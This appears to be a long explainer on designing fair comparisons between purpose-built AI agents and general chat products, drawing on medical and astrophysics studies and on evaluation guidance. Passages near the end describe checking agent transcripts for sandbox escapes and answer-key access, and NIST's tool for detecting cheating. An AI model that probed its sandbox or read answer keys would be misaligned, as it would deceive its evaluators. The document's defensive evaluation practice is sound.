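| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 | +26.2 | +30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 | +0.5 | +3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −8.6 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −18.0 | −30.2 |

*Average win differences in percentage points, from Feng and colleagues.*

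OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on accuracy (95% interval 18.4 to 30.8) measures how often physicians thought one answer was more accurate than another. Nobody marked the answers against a key, so the lead doesn't show how many more questions OpenEvidence got right. Many of the preferences were also mild, and the lead fell to 9.6 points when only "much better" counted as a win.

The physicians also spent a median of only 127 seconds on each comparison. In that time they had to read two answers and judge them on five criteria, so they could have looked up very little. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, although these physicians could not see the citations. They may have relied on guidelines and studies named in the text of the answers, or on a general impression of authority.

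OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians who responded. The researchers had no affiliation with the company. They fixed the analysis in advance, and the statistician who ran it did not know which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings for others to check. These precautions protect the analysis from bias, but they don't affect which questions came in through the platform or who chose to answer the survey.

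The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of the 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders gave OpenEvidence a 33.8-point lead on accuracy, compared with 22.6 points among those without accounts. Based on the published intervals, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so familiarity with the product probably helped it. But familiarity can't explain the whole lead, because physicians without accounts also clearly preferred OpenEvidence.

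Answer length had a larger effect on the results of some general models. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. It may therefore have placed last partly because its answers were short, which an instruction to write more could have changed. OpenEvidence was ahead on accuracy by 35.9 points when its answer was longer and by 17.2 when it was shorter.

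Feng and colleagues say their results show how the systems perform for a clinician using a general user interface. Their method doesn't support that claim, because all the answers came through APIs. The Stanford audit found that a model can score differently in its chat product than through its API.

### Why might the results differ?

The two studies differed in almost every respect except the access route and search setting of the general models:

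| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to general models | API, web search on | API, web search on |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser | API |
| Date of OpenEvidence's answers to real questions | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Source of real questions | NYU Langone's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
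| Graders of real questions | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method of grading | Score for each answer | Choice between two answers |
| Format of answers | Each system's own | Identical for all |

Newer general models probably don't explain the difference between the two studies, because newer versions would normally do better against OpenEvidence, not worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies, though Vishwanath and colleagues used the preview version. Gemini scored highest on the NYU queries, but the physicians in Feng's study rated OpenEvidence above it on all five criteria.

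OpenEvidence itself may have improved, since the company could have changed its model or retrieval system in the four months between the two sets of answers. The switch from the browser to the API could also have helped. Feng and colleagues chose the API partly because answers copied from the website could lose formatting or be cut short. The date and the access route changed together, so the data can't show how much either one mattered. Outsiders also can't check whether the API ran the same system as the website.

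The source of the questions probably affected the results too. In each study, the real questions came from existing users of one of the competing types of system, and that type won. Clinicians may take different questions to each type. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician whom Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose, but takes difficult cases to a general model. If many clinicians do the same, the questions collected from each platform will be ones its users already think it handles well.

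But the questions can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench. When the models graded the answers, OpenEvidence trailed all three general models by more than 14 points. When Feng's physicians graded answers to a sample of 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points (95% interval 3.3 to 25.3). The two gaps are on different scales, but they are in opposite directions.

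OpenEvidence led by 24.7 points on questions from its own platform and by less on HealthBench. Its own questions may have favored it, but the published intervals are wide enough that a difference this large between the two leads would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The conflict on HealthBench must come from something other than the benchmark, possibly the grading. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy. The three models' combined rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' rankings (an average of −0.067).

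This casts doubt on the NYU team's HealthBench scores, which came from a panel of models from the same three companies. But it doesn't explain the reversal, because the model judges' ratings in Feng's study generally matched the physicians' in placing OpenEvidence first. The NYU panel also had the narrower task of checking each answer against specific criteria, which leaves less room for a model to favour its own style. Other possible explanations for the HealthBench result are the version of OpenEvidence tested and how it was accessed, since the NYU team's answers dated from 2025.

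Formatting probably explains part of the difference on the real questions. The NYU clinicians marked OpenEvidence down for clarity, while Feng's physicians saw all the answers in the same layout. If the NYU team's overall score is a plain average of the four criteria, we can work out OpenEvidence's average on the other three:

(4 × 3.24 − 2.84) / 3 = 3.37

That is still below the general models' overall scores of 3.52 to 3.62, so poor clarity alone does not explain why OpenEvidence scored lower. It could still have lowered the other grades, since a reader may miss a correct point in a disorganised answer.

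Feng and colleagues also say that their graders came from many hospitals and judged questions in their own field, while the twelve NYU graders came from one institution and were not known to be matched to questions by specialty. A specialist may notice an error or an outdated treatment that another doctor would miss. Testing this would require giving the same answers to both kinds of grader. Feng's answers are public, so that half of the experiment is possible, but the full set of NYU queries is not public.

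In these studies, the general models did better on the queries NYU clinicians sent to their GPT service in early 2026, while OpenEvidence did better on the questions its own users asked that June. Neither result shows which system would do better on questions from a hospital that uses both.

### Other medical tests

A benchmark from China shows how much the type of question can matter when the graders stay the same. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. Eight of the systems were general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and two were medical systems, OpenEvidence and the Chinese-developed Baichuan-M4.

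The items had three levels. Multiple-choice questions tested knowledge of clinical guidelines. Standardised scenarios stated a clinical problem and supplied only the information needed to solve it. Real-world scenarios gave a full laboratory report and left the system to identify the problem. For both types of scenario, the score is the share of available points a system earned, and an answer with a safety-critical error earned nothing.

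| Level | Range of the ten systems | OpenEvidence's score | OpenEvidence's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised scenarios | 0.292 to 0.658 | 0.363 | 7th |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.182 to 0.447 | 0.447 | 1st |

*Results from Zhao and colleagues.*

On the guideline questions, all ten systems scored between 0.975 and 0.997, a difference of seven questions out of 319. Multiple-choice tests of this kind, which resemble MedQA, therefore no longer distinguish between strong systems. OpenEvidence ranked below most of its rivals on the standardised scenarios but first on laboratory reports. Baichuan-M4 came first on the standardised scenarios and second on the real-world ones.

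The correlation between the rankings on the two types of scenario was 0.19, but with only ten systems the 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73. Zhao and colleagues ran each item once and did not test whether the differences between systems were statistically significant. As in the NYU study, they used OpenEvidence's website but reached most of the other systems through APIs. Here OpenEvidence still came first on the laboratory reports.

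The scoring may also have affected the ranking. Some points went only to answers that stated the relevant rule and named a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts did not ask for sources. A product designed to cite evidence might earn these points more easily, but one that relied on American guidelines might miss them. OpenEvidence's clearest strengths were in other areas, with the highest scores for clinical calculations (0.624) and for applying evidence to the patient (0.702). Baichuan-M4 was best at matching a case to the evidence.

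Longer answers also scored higher. When the researchers asked two of the models for brief, normal and detailed answers, scores rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Adjusting all ten systems' scores for length reduced OpenEvidence's real-world score from 0.447 to 0.424 but left it in first place.

Other medical comparisons have had mixed results. A specialised model narrowly beat the best general one on NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark of the safety of medical advice. But *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports that ChatGPT-5 Thinking received higher ratings than OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed in a blinded study at several centres. Prof. Valmed is certified as a medical device under European rules, which allows clinicians to use it with patient data. That may matter more to a hospital than a small difference in ratings.

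### A test in astrophysics

Outside medicine, the comparison can depend on a single step that the purpose-built system always performs. *ASTRA* (White, 2026) describes a system that analyses astronomical data and then checks the result against physics. A language model's interpretation cannot bypass or overrule this check.

White compared ASTRA with general agents that could run code, and with a conventional statistical program. The task was to analyse filaments, long strands of gas in space, using observations from the Herschel space telescope. Whether gravity can make a filament collapse depends on its mass per unit of length. The critical value is:

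critical mass per unit length = 2σ² / G

Here σ measures the spread of velocities in the gas and G is the gravitational constant. A filament below this value is *subcritical*. An analysis therefore fits a relationship to the measurements and compares the fit with a benchmark derived from this formula.

The general agents fitted the data as well as ASTRA did, but they rarely derived the benchmark. They split evenly on the physical conclusion across identical runs, so a tester who ran an agent only once could have reported either answer. In six further runs, White gave the agents a wrong benchmark to see whether they would notice, and they adopted it every time.

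White had also planted an error in ASTRA's store of knowledge, which gave the benchmark as √2 instead of 1/√2. The wrong value makes the filaments seem to need something extra to confine them, although they are subcritical by the correct value. ASTRA derived the correct value from the governing equations and replaced the wrong one.

This is good evidence that the physics check is useful for this task. It is weaker evidence that ASTRA is better at astrophysics in general, because its developer chose a task that depends on the step the system was built to perform. White's claim is also narrower. The design guarantees that the check will run, but the check could still contain a mistake or rely on a wrong assumption. The tests on real data reproduced results astronomers already knew, and White does not claim any discoveries.

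The experiment also included a model specialised by training rather than by the software around it. AstroLLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model trained further on astronomy, completed none of its six runs in the same harness as the general agents. White warns against drawing conclusions about all astronomy models from this one, and earlier results support that caution. Another astronomy model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) recalled less astronomy than the general model it was built from, but one with 70 billion matched leading general models on astronomy questions.

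## How should a fair comparison be designed and reported?

The two studies of OpenEvidence differed in their models, questions, graders and layout, so nobody can tell which difference led to the opposite verdicts. The firm with the spreadsheet agent can avoid much of that confusion by deciding what it wants to claim before it decides what to test. *Best Practice* (2026) likewise asks evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, because both affect every later choice. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union.

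The firm might want to claim that its agent handles sales workbooks better than ChatGPT, that its specialised design was worth months of work, or that a model needs tools to do this job well. Each claim requires comparing a different pair of systems, so a test of the agent against ChatGPT can support only the first.

### Four arms

Four configurations, or *arms*, are enough for all of these claims. Each arm attempts the same 100 workbooks. The scores are invented:

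| Arm | What it contains | Workbooks right |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent | The firm's own harness, with its instructions, list of drinks and checks | 62 |
| Plain harness | The same model, tools and files in a simple general-purpose harness | 57 |
| Chat product | ChatGPT as a subscriber gets it | 50 |
| Bare model | The same model through the API, with the workbook as text and no tools | 38 |

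The agent leads ChatGPT by 12 points, and the score of the plain harness divides that lead in two:

62 − 50 = (62 − 57) + (57 − 50) = 5 + 7

The agent and the plain harness share a model, tools and files, so the 5 points are the effect of the specialised design. The firm still has to decide what counts as design. If its agent has a special function for reading till records and the plain harness gets that function too, the 5 points come from the instructions, the checks and the order of the work. If the plain harness gets only a general code runner, the 5 points also include the function's effect. Similarly, the firm could paste the list of drinks into the plain harness's prompt to see whether the list alone explains the lead.

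The other 7 points cover everything that separates the plain harness from ChatGPT, including the system prompt, file handling, sandbox, tools, thinking level and possibly the model version. A fifth arm that runs the API model closest to ChatGPT's in the plain harness could help separate the model's effect from the rest. If it scored 54, the model would account for 3 of the 7 points and the rest of ChatGPT for 4. But the firm could match the two models only by name, as in the Stanford audit.

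The model scores 19 points higher in the plain harness with tools than it does bare. This harness also lets the model work in several steps, see its errors and use more computation, so the 19 points measure the combined effect of these and the tools. The difference also depends on how much of the workbook was lost when it was converted to text for the bare model. A firm that tested its agent only against the bare model would report a lead of 24 points, even though a plain harness with a code runner would provide most of that gain.

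Each part of the agent's lead over ChatGPT is harder to measure than the whole lead. Suppose that, out of 100 workbooks, the agent alone is right on 13 and the plain harness alone is right on 8. The paired 95% interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −4 to 14 points, so the agent's design might not help at all. At that rate of disagreement, the firm would need about 650 workbooks for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. With 100, it can report that its agent beat ChatGPT but can't say much about why.

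### Matched conditions or each system at its best?

A tester can match the conditions for every system or run each one in the setup that suits it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue for matching in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*. They want to measure models, so they treat differences in prompts, memory, tools and test environments as noise. Some of this noise is hard to spot in a score. OpenAI's own API may accept a prompt that Microsoft's Azure service rejects under its content policy, even for the same model, and a grader who sees only the missing answer would blame the agent. OpenAI's API also rejects some loosely specified tool inputs that Gemini's accepts, so a tool can fail with one provider before the model has done anything.

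Zhu and colleagues propose that researchers share one open-source harness, standard tool definitions and frozen copies of any websites or databases the tasks need. Without frozen copies, a benchmark's questions can become unanswerable. When another team replaced live search in the web-search benchmark BrowseComp with a fixed collection of saved pages, it found that many of the original questions could no longer be answered because websites had changed or disappeared.

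Identical conditions can suit one system and handicap another. The International Network points out that a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The same is true of a harness. In *SciWorkBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex, so requiring Claude Code for every model would understate Gemini's ability.

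Zhu and colleagues accept that a shared harness could favour common designs over unusual ones, and that a frozen environment is less realistic than the live web. They suggest standardising only the parts that affect evaluation, and using such tests to supplement real-world trials. A more basic difficulty is that the firm wants to test its own harness, so it can't swap in a standard one, and nobody outside OpenAI can move ChatGPT into another harness. Zhu and colleagues' framework is a good specification for the plain-harness arm, but it can't replace the other arms.

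The choice therefore depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether the specialised design helps, the firm should match the model, tools, files, sandbox and budget. To find out which system its clients should use, it should leave ChatGPT's normal features on, including any that its own agent lacks. The International Network recommends scoring every system with the same criteria and graders, whatever the goal.

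### Time and money

A system that can spend more on each task will often score higher. In 2024, *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, compared three published coding agents with a much simpler strategy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, explored alternative solutions or reflected on their mistakes. The simpler strategy asked GPT-4 again whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times and at a gradually rising temperature.

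The best agent was not significantly more accurate than this strategy. Two of the three agents cost over 50% more, and the other cost over 50 times more. The models are now obsolete, and the researchers acknowledged that reflection and debugging might help with harder problems. But their reasoning still holds, because a higher score doesn't prove that a design is better if simply trying again also raises the score.

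Suppose the firm's agent spends $1.50 on each workbook and the plain harness spends 30 cents. For the same money, the plain harness could attempt each workbook five times and give the most common answer. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of being right, at least three of the five would be right with probability:

10(0.57)³(0.43)² + 5(0.57)⁴(0.43) + (0.57)⁵ = 0.63

That is slightly better than the agent's 62%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the plain harness would fail on some workbooks every time. Even so, the firm should try this before it attributes the 5 points to its design.

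Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the number of tokens as well as the cost in dollars, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. They also show that a test can misstate costs by grouping questions unrealistically. NovelQA, a benchmark about long novels, asks all its questions about a book at once. This way, retrieving relevant passages cost half as much as giving the model the whole novel. When the team asked the questions one at a time, as a reader would, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much, with about the same accuracy. If the firm's clients send one workbook at a time, its cost test should also use one workbook at a time.

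Zhu and colleagues also want researchers to report tokens, time and number of steps, but they would standardise the harness first. Kapoor and colleagues leave developers free to design the system and ask what it achieves for the money. Kapoor's approach suits a purpose-built agent better, but it can be roughly extended to a chat product. ChatGPT does not show users how many tokens it uses, but a tester can record the time, the thinking level and the price of the plan. If a $200 monthly plan covered 500 chats, each would cost 40 cents, plus the tester's labour.

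The agent and the plain harness can have the same limits on time, steps and spending. A tight limit favours whichever system needs fewer steps, so the firm should set limits that few runs reach and report how many runs reached them.

A fair comparison also needs a rule for the number of attempts. Zhu and colleagues favour *pass@k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, with the same k for every system. With five attempts, a system that is right half the time would score about 97% if each attempt were independent. Pass@k is reasonable for code that a program can test. But a client with five different sales totals can't tell which is right, so the average score over single attempts is more useful here.

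### Tuning and the choice of tasks

The firm has spent months adjusting its agent and may spend ten minutes on the prompt for ChatGPT. To correct this, it could allow each system the same number of hours or revisions, and have someone who wants ChatGPT to win write the ChatGPT prompt. Equal effort will usually produce different prompts for different systems. An ordinary subscriber wouldn't put in this much effort, so ChatGPT's score with a simple one-line question is also worth reporting.

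The firm needs separate workbooks for all this tuning. If it revises a prompt until the agent does well on the 100 test workbooks, some of the improvement will apply only to those workbooks. The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. It adds that the absolute numbers of items matter more than the percentages.

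Splitting a small set of tasks between tuning and testing makes the result much less precise. If the firm kept only 27 of its 100 workbooks for the final test, the margin of error on a 12-point lead over ChatGPT would grow from about 10 points to 19. It would do better to use all 100 for the test and collect other workbooks for tuning.

New workbooks aren't enough if they resemble the old ones too closely. Kapoor and colleagues describe STeP, an agent that led the WebArena leaderboard with a score of 35.8%. WebArena consists of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, and STeP's developers had written procedures for specific tasks in it. To find a user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the site's address, a method that would fail if the site changed its address format. This suited the developers' own purpose, but the score was misleading for anyone choosing an agent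 to use on other websites. Of the 17 agent benchmarks the team reviewed, only five had suitable held-out tasks or plans to add them.

A suitable test set for the firm would come from clients whose files its developers have never seen. Before any system attempts the workbooks, someone outside the team could draw them at random from a pool described in the report. The choice of pool can still favour one side, as when both medical teams took real questions from users of one of the competing systems. If half the pool came from clients who now use ChatGPT for this work, the firm could report the results for each half separately.

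### Help during a run, refusals and failed uploads

A little human help can greatly change a result. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Suppose ChatGPT asks whether milkshakes count as drinks. If the tester answers, that information may decide the total, but starting again penalises ChatGPT for a sensible question. The firm could prepare a sheet of permitted answers in advance, or reply to every question with "Use your best judgement". Either rule works if it applies to all the arms and the tester records each reply.

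If clients will normally work alongside the system, a test without help may underestimate its value. Measuring how much a system helps people requires a different experiment, in which they do the work with and without it. NIST released a draft guide to this kind of evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in November, with comments open until 22 February. (SI stands for super intelligence.)

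The firm should also decide before the test how to score refusals and technical failures. Suppose ChatGPT gets 50 workbooks right and 40 wrong, refuses four, and fails to accept six uploads. Its score is 50% of all the workbooks, or 56% of the 90 it attempted. The first figure matters to a client who needs a sales total, since a failed upload leaves the job undone. The second is closer to measuring how well the system analyses a workbook it has received, which is what a researcher wants to know. If the firm reports the second figure, the agent's score must cover the same 90 workbooks, because the ten missing ones may be unusually large or awkward.

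Retries can hide these failures. If the tester tries three times to upload a file to ChatGPT before giving up, the agent's program should also get three attempts when it hits a connection error. But neither system should get another try just because the tester knows its total is wrong.

The order of the runs matters too, because ChatGPT may change during the study. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which put 61 medical questions to five public chatbots over five days, recommends that future studies query the systems at the same time or in random order. The firm can shuffle the workbooks and alternate between the arms.

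### Grading without knowing the system

A program can check a sales total against the right answer, but a written sales report needs human graders or a model as judge, and both may favour a system they recognise. The firm can remove product names, put the answers in random order and ask graders to guess which system wrote each one. If they guess correctly far more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

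As in the two medical studies, the firm can give all the answers the same layout or leave each one as the system produced it. If it can do both, the difference between the results will show how much the presentation matters.

When a model grades the agent's work, the International Network recommends comparing the model's grades with human grades on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges. It also recommends saving the judge's logs, since a grading mistake can look the same as a mistake by the agent.

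### Switching features off and checking that they stayed off

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) shows how strictly a tester can match conditions when the harnesses run on the tester's own computers. Zhang and Li gave agents four genetics problems and 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, along with the data needed to answer those questions. Three Claude models ran in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 5 also ran in Biomni, a purpose-built biomedical agent.

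Every run began in a fresh sandbox that contained only the files for that task, in a folder with a random name. The agents had no web access, user settings, skills, memories or MCP servers. They received the same prompt each time the researchers changed the data for a task, and each run had a limit of 40 minutes. Creating these conditions took different steps in each harness:

| Harness | What Zhang and Li changed |
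|---|---|
| Claude Code | Left only the shell and tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, and disabled background tasks |
| Codex | Disabled web search, memories, browser and computer use, apps, skill search and goals |
| Biomni | Left out its data collection, MCP servers and self-critique, and blocked network access except to the model's API |

Zhang and Li also had to repair Biomni, the purpose-built agent. It labelled the results of its code as the model's own words, which current Claude models reject, so the repaired version sent the same results as messages from the user. Without this change, Biomni might have failed for a reason unrelated to biology. Zhang and Li also gave it the same versions of the analysis packages as the other agents.

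They then checked that the restrictions had worked. In the transcripts of 2,944 runs, with 16,091 tool calls, they found no attempts to leave the sandbox, search the whole file system, use the network or open the benchmark's answers.

Files can contain unintended clues. During development, a file name left in a compressed file revealed to one agent that the researchers had edited its data. Zhang and Li then passed every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program to remove such traces. A hidden sheet or leftover comment in a sales workbook could reveal information in a similar way.

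Sonnet 5 answered all 18 questions correctly in both Claude Code, a general harness, and Biomni, a purpose-built agent, so the questions were too easy to show which was better. Matching the conditions also meant removing Biomni's collection of data, which a biologist might want to use. A laboratory choosing between the two products would need to test them on harder questions with that collection in place.

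Zhang and Li also asked the questions without the data, a control that any tester can copy. The Claude models still got 83% right, compared with 95% with the data, so most of their score did not depend on analysing the files. When they replaced gene names with meaningless labels in ten of the tasks, accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The firm could likewise ask for a sales total without attaching the workbook, and a correct answer would mean that the figure has leaked or is easy to guess.

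Checking every transcript matters because a sample can miss rare problems. If one run in 100 contains a leaked answer, a random sample of 50 transcripts will miss the problem about 60% of the time. NIST therefore built an AI tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. The International Network recommends testing such tools against human labels and reading failed or unusual runs in particular. Successful runs need the same attention, because an agent that finds the answer key will appear to have done well.

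The firm can apply these checks in full to its agent, the plain harness and the bare model, but in ChatGPT it can check only what appears on the screen.

### Current reporting guidance

The main guides each cover part of a comparison between an agent and a chat product. NIST released its draft AI 800-2 in January 2026 and introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is for people who test language models and agents on automatically graded benchmarks, and covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends that testers report the uncertainty in their scores and limit their claims to what the benchmark measured. It also treats internet access as an especially important choice.

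In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts per task largely as a balance between cost and certainty. They use five runs per task and recommend reporting how much each task's results vary. An agent that always fails on the same workbooks is easier to manage than one that fails on different workbooks each time, even if both score 70%. They also want reports to specify whether a person will check the work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that works alone.

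The International Network's July guide builds on NIST's draft. It says testers should keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. Agent tests are outside its formal scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them. NIST has also published a report on statistical models for benchmark scores. In August, it released a draft framework for organisations that design their own tests, as the firm is doing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method that can cover agents.

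The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) gives medical researchers guidance on reporting studies of chatbots' health advice. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, CHART emphasises reporting the model identifiers, how the researchers developed and submitted their prompts, the standard for a correct answer, how they saved the responses, and any potentially harmful advice. An earlier review cited in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* found that studies of health chatbots reported versions, dates and settings inconsistently.

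Studies that follow CHART can be clear about what they tested. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which covers vegetarian and vegan nutrition, defines the unit of comparison as the chat product with its recorded settings, not the model alone. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* warns readers not to treat the results as permanent rankings of the hidden models.

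A fully reported comparison can still be unfair. A study could list every date and setting but try each question only once, or use graders who know which product they are marking. CHART covers health advice, so a study of spreadsheets would also have to report details of files, sandboxes and tool calls.

The firm's main claim might read: "On 100 workbooks from clients new to our developers, our agent got 62 totals right and ChatGPT got 50, with one attempt each, between 1 and 5 December 2026." The table below lists the details that should accompany it. The last column applies mainly to ChatGPT, but API users also can't see some of what happens after a request arrives.

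| Item | Agent and other API arms: record | Chat product: record | Only the provider knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot or alias, and hosting company | Name in the menu, plan and any notice of a switch | Exact version that answered, and any hidden routing |
| Date and account | Time of each run | Time of each chat, country, and memory and history settings | Experimental group and unannounced updates |
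| Instructions | Full system prompt and all other prompts | Text typed and any custom instructions | Full system prompt and any other added context |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and output limit, where available | Thinking level | Values behind the thinking level |
| Tools | Tools offered and permitted, with every call and result | Features on or off, with visible steps and citations | Full tool list and any hidden calls |
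| Files | Original file, parser version and text sent to the model | Original file and any upload errors | Which parts of the file reached the model |
| Sandbox | Packages, memory, time limit and network rules | Visible code and error messages | Full configuration and resource limits |
| Budget | Tokens, cost, time, steps and retries | Time, number of messages and price of the plan | Tokens and computation used |
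| Human help | Every reply, correction and restart | Every reply, click and repeated upload | Nothing further |
| Failures | Refusals, errors and runs that reached a limit | Visible refusals, failed uploads and incomplete answers | Silent tool failures and the reason for a refusal |
| Tuning | Hours spent, practice workbooks and every revision | The same, for the prompt and custom instructions | Whether the provider trained the model on similar tasks |
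| Tasks and grading | Who chose the workbooks, the scoring rules and whether graders knew the system | The same | Whether the test questions were in the training data |
| Output | Raw responses, files and full transcripts | Whole conversation and any returned files | Text removed or changed before display |
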